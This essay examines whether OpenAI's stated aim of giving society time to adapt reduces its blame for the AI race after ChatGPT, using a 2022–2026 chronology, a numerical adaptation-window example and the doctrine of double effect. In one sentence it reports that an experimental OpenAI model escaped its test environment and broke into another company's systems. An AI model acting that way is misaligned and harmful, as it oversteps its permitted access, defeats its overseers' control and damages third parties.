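# Does OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt reduce its blame for speeding up AI competition?

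## OpenAI's stated reason for early release and the competition that followed

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its declared mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined in 2023 as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", benefits everyone. The company expects such systems to do a great deal of good but admits that they could also do grave harm. For years it has defended *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing successively more powerful systems to the public and learning from each release before making the next. Part of its argument is that this protects society, because people who have already lived with weak systems should be readier for strong ones, and governments should have had time to write rules.

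ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the most famous step in that series. Within ten weeks Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbots, and some critics trace the race that followed to OpenAI's launch. Whether OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt reduces its blame for that race is a question of both moral philosophy and recent technological history, so answering it requires a few defined terms and a chronology.

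### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment (OpenAI, 2022). To make it, OpenAI had tuned a model from the GPT-3.5 series for conversation; the series had finished training early that year. The company listed the chatbot's faults in the launch post, including false but plausible answers, and ran a contest with up to $500 in credits for users who reported problems. Few people inside the company seem to have expected it to attract many users. According to a press account that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

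On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive announced Bard, a conversational service that ran on Google's own language model, LaMDA (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Trusted testers received it at once, and he promised it to the wider public in the coming weeks. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described Bard as Google's answer to ChatGPT. On 7 February, Microsoft launched a preview of its Bing search engine and Edge browser with a chat function (Microsoft, 2023), hoping to gain ground on Google by being first (Bass, 2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the launch audience that the "race starts today" in search and that "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). OpenAI was therefore involved in the contest between the two larger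 companies, because it supplied the technology behind Microsoft's launch and had trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers.

On 24 February, about twelve weeks after launching ChatGPT and less than three weeks after the Google and Microsoft announcements, OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond", its fullest account of why it releases systems early. In March it released GPT-4, a more powerful model. OpenAI later wrote that it had worked on GPT-4's safety for more than six months between the end of training and the release, so it must already have had GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT.

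By then, talk of a race had spread well beyond the search business. In mid-March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that rivals might care far less than OpenAI about guardrails on their own versions of ChatGPT (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers working on ChatGPT-like*). A few days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper that draws on interviews with early signatories, adds that Google's management had declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review to release products sooner. The paper was not peer reviewed, and it relies on press reports for its account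 of Google.

These events show companies hurrying to put chatbots before the public. But the moral argument depends on *acceleration*, meaning competition between developers that brings forward the arrival of more powerful AI or weakens safety standards. Google built Bard on a model it already had, so its quick launch doesn't show that better models arrived earlier. The fast-track review is stronger evidence, since a shorter review may well be a weaker one. Increased spending may matter more than either. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for a massive increase in the use of language models, in public interest and in spending. If that is right, the launches of February 2023 were only the visible part of the effect, because the spending also pays for the next, larger models.

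### The reasons OpenAI gave

In February 2023, OpenAI argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster than it does now, and thought people would cope better if the change came in stages. It therefore wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world.

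OpenAI also said this time would let people, policymakers and institutions understand what was happening and experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, while the economy adapted and governments put regulation in place. It said society and AI would "co-evolve", and people could work out together what they wanted from the technology "while the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. It proposed a tight loop of release, feedback and correction instead. Releasing less powerful versions first would also mean fewer occasions on which developers had only one chance to get things right. The company added that it thought wider use of AI would generally do good, which is a reason for release unrelated to protection. But it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous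 deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. The dangers it named were malicious users, social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

In this reasoning, early release has two separate benefits. The developer learns how its system behaves and how people abuse it, and society gains time to adapt. A closed trial with a few thousand testers could teach the developer a good deal but leave the public and its legislators as unprepared as before. People who defend the release of ChatGPT as a warning to the world are appealing to the second benefit, which is the one relevant to blame for the race.

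In its November 2022 post launching ChatGPT, OpenAI mentioned user feedback, unknown risks that users might uncover, and lessons for deploying more capable systems, but not giving society time to adapt. It had given that reason before the race began, however. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released a series of models of increasing size. OpenAI (2024) later recalled saying at the time that this staged release was meant "to give people time to assess the properties of these models" and to discuss what they meant for society. Its stated motives for GPT-3, in 2020, were more mixed. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and access through OpenAI's own servers would make misuse easier to stop.

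### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI has restated this rationale many times, most bluntly in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), dated 5 April, six weeks after the February statement: "society must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". This version emphasised the limits of testing more than the February statement had. OpenAI argued that however long it tests a system in the laboratory, it cannot foresee every way people will use or abuse it, so it releases new systems gradually to a widening group and corrects them as it goes. It also claimed that people who had used the systems themselves made better partners in the debate about how to adopt them.

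In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, was asking for views on AI models whose parameters anyone can download. In its reply, OpenAI defined iterative deployment as gradually putting more capable AI into people's hands so that they can use it to improve their lives, and helping society adjust. It now tied this practice to its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for grading how dangerous a model is, and promised not to release any model it graded "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards reduced the danger to "Medium".

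The 2025 version rests on a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, which would make it sensible only to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. It now expected a continuous series of ever more useful systems, where learning from the present system is the way to make the next one safe and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It suggested that observers who expected a sudden jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. thezvi replied that the main effects of the release, the rush of interest and money, have little to do with whether progress is smooth. This is a strong reply, because someone can accept that progress is continuous and still think that ChatGPT sped it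 up.

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called the policy controversial at the time but "one of our best decisions ever". His *Our principles* (April 2026) is the latest full restatement of the policy under its old name. In it, he wrote that society has to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it before the best path becomes clear, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He added that OpenAI did not mean this as its only safety strategy.

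Since then OpenAI has spoken more of slowing down. In June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) hoped for an international body that could, among other things, slow the most advanced development when society's resilience needed to catch up. In July, after an experimental OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems, Altman said on a podcast that developers may have to pace their work so that society has time to "harden", according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman argued for building smarter AI but also for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they also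 proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Shared standards like these would keep the more cautious laboratories from falling behind the rest.

OpenAI's stated aim of giving society time to adapt stayed much the same from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 it proposed to do this by releasing systems early, and by 2026 it was also proposing to build them more slowly. The two approaches are compatible, since a developer can release what it has and take longer over what comes next, but the change suggests that OpenAI no longer expects gradual release alone to provide enough time. Four years of consistent statements are good evidence of a settled policy, but weaker evidence of why the company released ChatGPT in November 2022.

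### Judging an act and judging the agent

An everyday example helps define the moral terms. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital drives far above the speed limit and hits a cyclist.

Her passenger's recovery is an *intended* effect, because it is her goal. She also intends the speed, as her means, but she does not intend to hit anyone. If she knows that cyclists use this road and thinks, as she accelerates, that she may well hit one, the danger is *foreseen*, because she expects it without aiming at it. If she doesn't think of the danger but a careful driver would have, it is merely *foreseeable*. A person can foresee a risk without being sure that the harm will come, and people who launch a new technology are usually in this position.

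These words describe the driver's state of mind, while others describe how we judge what she did. Suppose the passenger is bleeding to death, no ambulance can reach him and the road looks almost empty. Speeding may then be right, in which case she has a *justification*, which means that her act was not wrong. That holds even though it ended badly, because justification in this sense depends on what she had reason to expect when she set out. Now suppose the wound is obviously slight, so speeding is wrong. If the accident that hurt her passenger also left her too dazed to judge, she has an *excuse*, which means that she acted wrongly but is not to blame. Finally, suppose the wound is slight and her head is clear, but she speeds because she is anxious for her friend. She is to blame, but less than someone who drives that fast for fun. This is *mitigation*, and it lowers her *culpability*, the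 degree to which she deserves blame.

The driver wants to help her passenger in every version, but the verdicts differ. In the first, the state of the wound and of the road mostly justifies her. In the second, the blow to the head excuses her. Her good intention reduces her blame only in the third, and it doesn't remove it. A different driver might speed because she is late for work and remember her passenger when the police arrive. The intention she then states is admirable, but she didn't have it while she was speeding.

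OpenAI's case raises the same issues on a larger scale, with one complication. The driver's passenger and the cyclist are different people, but OpenAI wanted to give time to the same public that loses time if competition brings powerful AI sooner. Was releasing ChatGPT justified, given what the company had reason to expect? Was its stated protective aim sincere? If the aim was sincere but the release was unjustified, how much does the aim reduce the blame? These questions need separate answers, because a sincere company can act wrongly and a company with mixed motives can do the right thing. Two further defences, that another firm would soon have launched a similar chatbot anyway and that rivals chose freely to respond, are about causation rather than intention.

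## The argument that early release gives society time to adapt

Whether OpenAI was justified in releasing ChatGPT depends partly on whether early release really gives society more time to adapt. OpenAI's statements since 2023 add up to roughly this argument:

1. Very powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company does.
2. Societies adapt to a technology more by living with it than by hearing warnings about it.
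3. Weak systems are safer to learn from than strong ones.
4. Releasing weak systems to the public provides the experience.
5. So releasing AI early and in steps is safer than developing it in secret and then releasing one very powerful system.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because none of them is about when powerful AI will arrive. If early release brings that date closer, society starts adapting sooner but also has to finish sooner. The premises also have problems.

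### How strong the premises are

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that the possible benefits of AGI were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Falling costs are better evidence that powerful AI will come anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. It also cites a claim by another company, Mosaic, two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Another estimate in the paper is that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. With so many organisations able to build the technology, no single company could hold it back.

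But someone who thinks AI cannot be stopped forever may still think it can be delayed by ten years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), pointed out that the forecast on the site Metaculus for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had moved in one year from about 2043 to 2031. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Still, if even part of that shift was real and came from the work of companies like OpenAI, the people trying to learn how to control such systems had lost years in which to do it.

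Some historical examples support the idea that societies learn by experience. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, made this case in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* (2025). She said that people had predicted ruin from the printing press, the telephone and television, and that society had a good record of absorbing such things. The oldest example in the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* is fire, which burned down cities until people learned to build with fire-resistant materials.

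Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known, so a lack of experience did not cause the delay. After a fire, people could rebuild the city with better materials, but some of the disasters OpenAI fears might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Governments also sometimes act on forecasts. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks before AI tools that find software flaws had spread. A defender of OpenAI could reply that officials believed this forecast only because they had already seen what weaker AI could do.

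Weak systems seem safer to learn from because mistakes with them do less harm. Some of the lessons are hard to predict. About two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that people often misused its models in different ways from those it had feared most.

Lessons from a weak system may not apply to a strong one. Alexander gives the example of a researcher studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s, who would have learned nothing useful about controlling today's AI. Similarly, researchers in 2023 could study how to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing weapons. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

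Altman heard a version of this objection before he published the February 2023 statement. He had sent a draft to Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Soares recounts in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that he told Altman deploying weak systems would not remove the situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. He also did not expect it to smooth out the sudden changes he thought were coming. Altman had hoped in the draft to "avoid" a one-chance situation by learning from weaker systems, but in the final version he hoped to "minimize" such situations, which is a more modest and more defensible claim.

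Public release gives society experience with AI, and Toner recalled a huge burst of interest after ChatGPT, but there are other ways to learn. Soares mentioned research into how existing models work on the inside. Governments can require companies to report large training runs before a system exists, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest, and outside experts can test a finished system before the public gets it. A release also need not be open to everyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one that anybody can download and inspect.

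However, these alternatives mostly teach specialists. Few schoolteachers read reports on AI safety tests, but a great many have had pupils who used ChatGPT. Public release therefore works best for getting ordinary people's attention. It is less useful as preparation for the worst dangers, such as attacks on the power grid, because a teacher doesn't learn about those from catching pupils who hand in a chatbot's essays, even if she learns to set different homework.

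### What adaptation consists of

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given that the capability exists and has spread to a certain extent. Making the AI itself safer, or restricting who can use it, is therefore a different kind of protection. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret documents and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details, which is *avoidance*. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open secret files, which is *defence*. It can also keep some false documents on its servers so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief has stolen, which is *remedy* because it limits the damage after the theft.

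To adapt, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones, and check whether they work. Early release mostly helps with identifying risks. Carrying out a response takes money, competent institutions and often agreement between countries, none of which a chatbot provides. A society given more time may therefore still fail to adapt.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this work should happen after the most advanced models gain an ability and before widely available models do. She calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". The first AI system with a given ability is usually very expensive to build, but the cost of copying that ability then falls quickly. In the podcast interview she estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had matched one kind of American model after a month or two and another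 after six to nine months. During the gap, governments know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do. They can help the operators of power and water systems improve their security, stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, and check who is ordering synthetic DNA.

Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which abilities are coming. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers and did not give away the model, so the release didn't by itself end the buffer. Competition might still shorten it, because with more companies close behind the leader, one of them is likely to offer a cheap equivalent sooner.

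OpenAI has recently put more emphasis on this kind of practical work. *AI progress and recommendations* considers the possibility that society will struggle to adapt to AI in the "normal way". In that case, the company does not expect ordinary regulation to do much, and it proposes close cooperation with governments and a wider "AI resilience ecosystem". Altman and Pachocki compare such protections to the seatbelts and other systems that made cars broadly beneficial. In his April 2026 statement of principles, Altman called for medical defences that work against many pathogens and for the rapid use of AI to secure important software. Somebody has to pay for and build these protections, and public familiarity with chatbots seems unlikely to produce them by itself.

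The alternative to adaptation is to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands permanently, which would be difficult and risky. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points to the decades of diplomacy, and even military confrontation, that went into limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Those efforts could partly succeed because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is scarce. Toner makes a similar comparison and concludes that adaptation is the better strategy against misuse, but she has little confidence in it if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also does not offer it as a defence against AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience with. This limits OpenAI's argument, since loss of control is one of the dangers the company takes most seriously.

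### An invented example

The *adaptation window* is the time between when the public first takes real notice of a technology and when its dangerous form arrives. It usually starts earlier than Toner's buffer, because people can notice AI in general long before anyone can foresee a particular dangerous ability.

Suppose that AI companies develop their systems in secret. The public finds out in year 5, perhaps through a leak, and dangerous AI arrives in year 10, so society has 5 years to adapt. The numbers in this example are invented.

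Now suppose a company releases a weak system in year 0. If nothing else changed, the window would be 10 years, twice as long as before. But the release may start a race that makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. If it arrives 3 years sooner, in year 7, the window is 7 years, still longer than under secrecy. If it arrives 6 years sooner, in year 4, the window is only 4 years, and the public would have had more time if the company had kept the system secret.

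Early release gives society more time to adapt only if it brings notice forward by more than it brings arrival forward. The time gained is the difference between the two. In the example, notice comes 5 years earlier, so early release gains no time if competition brings arrival forward by 5 years or more.

This rule creates a problem for people who defend OpenAI by saying that another company would soon have released a similar chatbot. If they are right, OpenAI is less responsible for the race, but it also deserves less credit for the warning. Suppose a rival would have released one in year 1. OpenAI's release then brought notice forward by only one year, and it lengthened the window only if it brought arrival forward by less than that.

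The example so far assumes that every year is equally useful, which is unlikely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two outsiders, gives reasons to value the later years more. In those years, researchers can experiment on systems that are already powerful, and governments, which often regulate in response to events, have events to respond to. The paper uses this point to support a more controversial claim, that AGI may be safer if it comes soon.

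Suppose each of the first five years is worth only half as much as a later year, because only weak systems exist to study. If early release leads to arrival in year 7, the five early years count as 2.5 and the last two count in full, for a total of 4.5. Under secrecy, the window begins in year 5, so its five years still count in full, for a total of 5. Early release is now slightly worse. It would be better only if an early year were worth more than 60 per cent of a later one.

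A supporter of early release could answer that competition would also make moderately powerful systems arrive sooner, so the period with only weak ones would be shorter than five years. If it lasted 3.5 years, the window would count as 5.25, and early release would again be slightly better. Because such a small change in the assumptions reverses the result, nobody should be very confident that early release gives society more useful time than secrecy.

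The result also depends on what we compare early release with. Suppose the company instead releases its systems more slowly, to small groups first. The public notices in year 1, and a milder race brings dangerous AI in year 9. Society then has a window of 8 years to adapt, or 6 if the early years count half as much.

| Plan | Notice | Arrival | Window | Window if years before year 5 count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
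| Secret development | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 5 |
| Early release, arrival 3 years sooner | Year 0 | Year 7 | 7 years | 4.5 |
| Early release, arrival 6 years sooner | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years | 2 |
| Slower staged release | Year 1 | Year 9 | 8 years | 6 |

If secrecy is the only alternative, early release can seem to give society two extra years to adapt, but it gives society a year less than the slower plan would. The example can't show that a slower release would have led to a milder race, because that is one of its assumptions. It does show, however, that defenders of early release have to say what else the company could have done, and they can't do that just by citing OpenAI's preference for a gradual transition over a sudden one.

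OpenAI used the slower method with GPT-2. As Solaiman describes, it released the model in stages over nine months, during which OpenAI and outside partners studied the possible harms. Altman now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, although he credits that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history in its 2025 account. Staged release can also go wrong. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator on a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

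### Releasing and then waiting

Alexander accepted, for the sake of argument, that society needs experience of weak AI. But he objected that this supports a version of gradualism in which a company releases one AI system, waits until society has fully adapted to it and researchers have learned all they can from it, and only then releases the next. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to ChatGPT or the Bing chatbot, and GPT-4 was already on its way.

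This objection is consistent with how the adaptation window is measured. The window runs from when the public notices a technology to when its dangerous form arrives, so each year of delay after the public notices adds a year to it. Releasing a model gives the public notice, but only delaying the dangerous form preserves the time to adapt. OpenAI's months of safety work delayed GPT-4's release, but that delay gave the public no time to adapt to GPT-4, because the public didn't yet have it.

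Alexander's rule is too strict, since nobody could say when a society had "fully" adapted to anything. Toner's version is more workable. She thinks iterative deployment is a good approach as long as the developer is confident that a release will have no severe and irreversible consequences, and she wants criteria for when to stop. She also prefers conditional pauses to fixed ones, meaning a developer would not continue until it understood its system well enough or had reduced the risks to a certain level. A company could adopt that rule without deciding whether society was ready in every respect.

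OpenAI could reply that it intends to slow down later. In February 2023 it wrote that slowing down at critical moments might be important to give society time to adapt, and in April 2026 Altman expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious problems before going further. Alexander himself argued that a responsible company should save its lead until just before AI becomes dangerous. If the company is two years ahead of its rivals, pausing then would give researchers two more years to study systems much like the dangerous ones, whereas pausing now would give them two more years to study chatbots.

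That plan works only if OpenAI still has its lead when it needs to slow down. Alexander doubted it would, because at least three competitors had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. Without a lead, OpenAI could slow the arrival of dangerous AI only by persuading its rivals to slow down too, which is harder once they are racing. If the release of ChatGPT helped start the race, it also weakened the case for waiting later.

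Another possible reply is that one company achieves little by waiting. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* raises the possibility that if a developer holds a system back, someone else will deploy something similar later, and the public will then face a bigger jump in what AI can do. This is a serious problem for Alexander's proposal, which seems to assume that one company controls the timetable. But the reply is more convincing for a mid-ranked company than for the leader, because the others may be hurrying mainly to catch up with the leader.

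The public might also adapt only after a frightening incident. In what Alexander calls the fire alarm argument, an AI system eventually does something terrible but limited, such as killing a few people, and governments start to take the danger seriously. It would be much better for this to happen five years before truly dangerous AI arrives than five months before. As with product launches, moving faster now might lengthen that interval if it brings the first such incident forward by more than it brings forward the most dangerous systems.

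People may not respond sensibly. Toner observes that it is hard to predict what will alarm the public. Many people were disturbed when Bing's chatbot tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, although Toner thought the conversation did no real harm. She also fears an overreaction like the one that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when she thinks new rules practically killed the American nuclear industry.

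Alexander was sceptical of all these replies, partly because they require companies that are hurrying now to become cautious later, when their products will be worth much more. He compared such companies to an oil company that promises to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling in the meantime.

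## The doctrine of double effect and what it requires

Releasing ChatGPT alerted the public to AI earlier, but it may also have brought dangerous AI closer. If OpenAI wanted only to alert the public, its defenders can appeal to the *doctrine of double effect*, a principle that Catholic theologians developed and that secular philosophers now apply to war and medicine. Under strict conditions, the doctrine permits causing harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

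### From self-defence to four conditions

The doctrine began with the question of whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine thought a private person could not rightly do so, because such killing came from loving oneself too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomas Aquinas disagreed in the thirteenth century, arguing that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". People who fight off an attacker intend to save their own lives and may not intend the attacker's death. But Aquinas also held that anyone who uses more violence than the defence needs acts wrongly, however good the intention.

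Aquinas also held people responsible for some things they did not intend. Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse discuss his example of a drunkard in *Responsibility in world business* (Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, 2004), a collection on the harmful side effects of companies' work. The man may be too drunk to choose what he does, but he chose to drink, so he is responsible for the misdeeds that follow.

Later theologians applied the idea far beyond self-defence. Rovie (2006), in *Reevaluating Double Effect*, argues that the version now in use is quite different from Aquinas's own. Its best-known statement comes from the Jesuit Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). In his version, a person may do something that she expects to have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

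1. The act is good in itself, or at least not bad.
2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. She has a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The driver taking her bleeding passenger to hospital may meet all four conditions, since hitting a cyclist would not help the passenger, and the danger to his life may be grave enough to justify endangering others. If his wound is slight, she still meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth.

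Mangan called the principle a guide to prudent judgment and warned against treating it as a mathematical formula. The fourth condition, *proportionality*, requires the most judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five considerations that the Catholic tradition uses to assess it: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how closely it follows, how certain it is, and how strong the agent's duty is to prevent it. These can conflict. A disaster caused by hurried AI development would be extremely bad, but in 2022 it was also uncertain and several steps removed from the launch of a chatbot.

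### The two bombers

The standard example comes from war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a weapons factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber attacks civilians in the hope that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. Even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people, many people think that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly and that the terror bomber is not.

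The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, distinguishes an intended harm from a side effect by asking whether the agent would still have achieved her aim if, against expectation, the harm had not happened. If all the civilians had left town the night before, the tactical bomber would still have destroyed the factory, but the terror bomber would have failed. The test does not settle every case, because some harms are so close to the agent's means that philosophers disagree about whether she intends them.

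Our moral opinions can also affect how we apply the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks OpenAI behaved badly may therefore be too quick to conclude that it wanted a race.

A tactical bomber might meet Mangan's four conditions and still be careless. For example, he could fly too high for any gun to reach him, and kill more civilians because he cannot aim well from there. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought proportionality alone was too weak to rule this out. He added that the agent must try to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, and must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. This is the *minimisation requirement*. The bomber may have to fly lower, or attack at night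 when the factory's neighbours are away.

Lene Bomann-Larsen, in her chapter of *Responsibility in world business*, points out that Walzer's requirement also gives evidence of what the agent intended. We can see whether a bomber put himself at risk to spare civilians, even though we can't read his mind. She goes too far in suggesting that this proves his intentions, since someone might take precautions just to avoid punishment. But we have good reason to doubt an agent who says he regrets a harm but won't give up anything to reduce it.

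### Unintended harm still needs a justification

The doctrine requires more than that a harm be unintended, so it does not clear OpenAI of blame just because OpenAI foresaw a race but did not intend one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may want only to relieve the pain, but that does not justify the dose, because the pain of kidney stones is not a grave enough reason to kill.

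The agent also remains responsible for side effects that she was justified in causing. As Uniacke explains, she must take the harm seriously when deciding what to do, avoid it if she can, and be able to account for it afterwards. During the Second World War, Norwegian resistance fighters sank a ferry to stop Germany from getting a cargo of heavy water, which they believed was vital for making an atomic bomb. They knew that civilians on board would die. Reichberg and Syse think the attack was justified, partly because warning the passengers would have endangered the mission. The fighters still had to account for the deaths, though they had a good justification.

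The mistake is old. *Double Think and Double Effect*, an essay from the nuclear age that went online in 2024, takes its title from a phrase of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She thought that Catholics had used "double think about double effect" to accept modern war too easily. People who want to do something harmful can always describe the harm as a side effect, so the doctrine is useful only if they take its other conditions equally seriously.

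An act that meets the conditions is permissible, but Uniacke notes that it need not be the best thing to do, or something the agent ought to do. A defence of OpenAI along these lines would therefore not have to show that releasing ChatGPT was the wisest choice, but it would have to show that the company took reasonable care.

### Quinn's distinction and an objection

In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different way to divide the cases. In *direct agency*, people suffer harm partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further her purpose. In *indirect agency*, she does not involve them in this way, or what she intends for them does not contribute to their harm.

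Imagine a drug company secretly tests a medicine on the people of a village. It hopes nobody will fall ill, so it does not intend any illness that follows. But it is using the villagers, so its agency is direct. If its factory instead leaks the same substance into their drinking water, the harm may be equally bad, but the company gains nothing from the villagers' presence, so its agency is indirect. Quinn thought harm through direct agency needed a greater benefit to justify it, though he did not think it was always wrong.

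Quinn's version covers people who use others without wanting to hurt them, but it may cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade involves himself directly in the act that kills him, and we admire him for it. We would judge the act very differently if someone else pushed him. The difference seems to depend on whether he chose the danger, which is not part of Quinn's distinction or Mangan's conditions.

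Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre raise this kind of problem as a general objection. They argue that the proportionality condition is vague, and that when we state exactly why a particular harm is permissible, the more specific principles we cite provide all the justification. McIntyre, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, discusses the example of a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with drugs that may shorten his life. Specialists report that such drugs rarely hasten death if doctors use them properly. Even if they did, much of the justification would be that the patient was already dying, was in great pain and had agreed to the treatment. The doctor does not weigh his agreement as a benefit against a harm.

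The bomber example also leaves out duties under the international rules of war. Armies must take all feasible precautions, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and move civilians under their control away from military targets as far as they can. A pilot could meet Mangan's conditions and still take part in an attack that breaks these rules.

This objection seems right about what justifies an act, but the doctrine is still useful. Doctors and generals can consult many rules about harming patients or civilians, while a company about to launch a chatbot in November 2022 had far less guidance on how much it could endanger the public by provoking its rivals. The doctrine at least identifies the questions such a company should have considered. It cannot settle how much extra danger is too much, so anyone who applies it to OpenAI has to argue for an answer.

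### A risk spread over everyone

The bomber can be almost certain that some of the people living near the factory will die. Acceleration instead raises the chance of a disaster that could affect everyone, by an unknown amount. The doctrine may still apply to it. *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of a company that sells a life-saving medicine to millions of people, knowing that a very small number will die of allergic reactions. Selling it may be justified, but the same risk would be much harder to accept if the medicine only treated acne.

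However, a medicine's makers can usually estimate the risk from trials, and the people who take it are mostly the people it is meant to help, who can read the warning and refuse. Nobody could run a trial to find out how much ChatGPT would speed up AI development, and people who have never used a chatbot cannot opt out of the consequences.

Even if the doctrine of double effect did not apply, OpenAI would need some other justification for risking faster competition. A defender might say the doctrine does not apply because the company had only a vague sense that rivals could respond, as any business does when it launches a product. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) does distinguish a foreseen bad effect from a general awareness of risk. Uniacke's account is more helpful. She says that a morally certain harm should count for more than a merely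 probable one, which implies that a probable harm still counts for something.

A company also cannot avoid blame by failing to think about the effects of its actions. Bomann-Larsen argues that agents have a duty to find out about the effects they could reasonably foresee. She would expect a company to know about its own pollution, but not to plan for an aeroplane crashing into its plant. A competitor's reaction to a successful product seems much more like the pollution than the crash.

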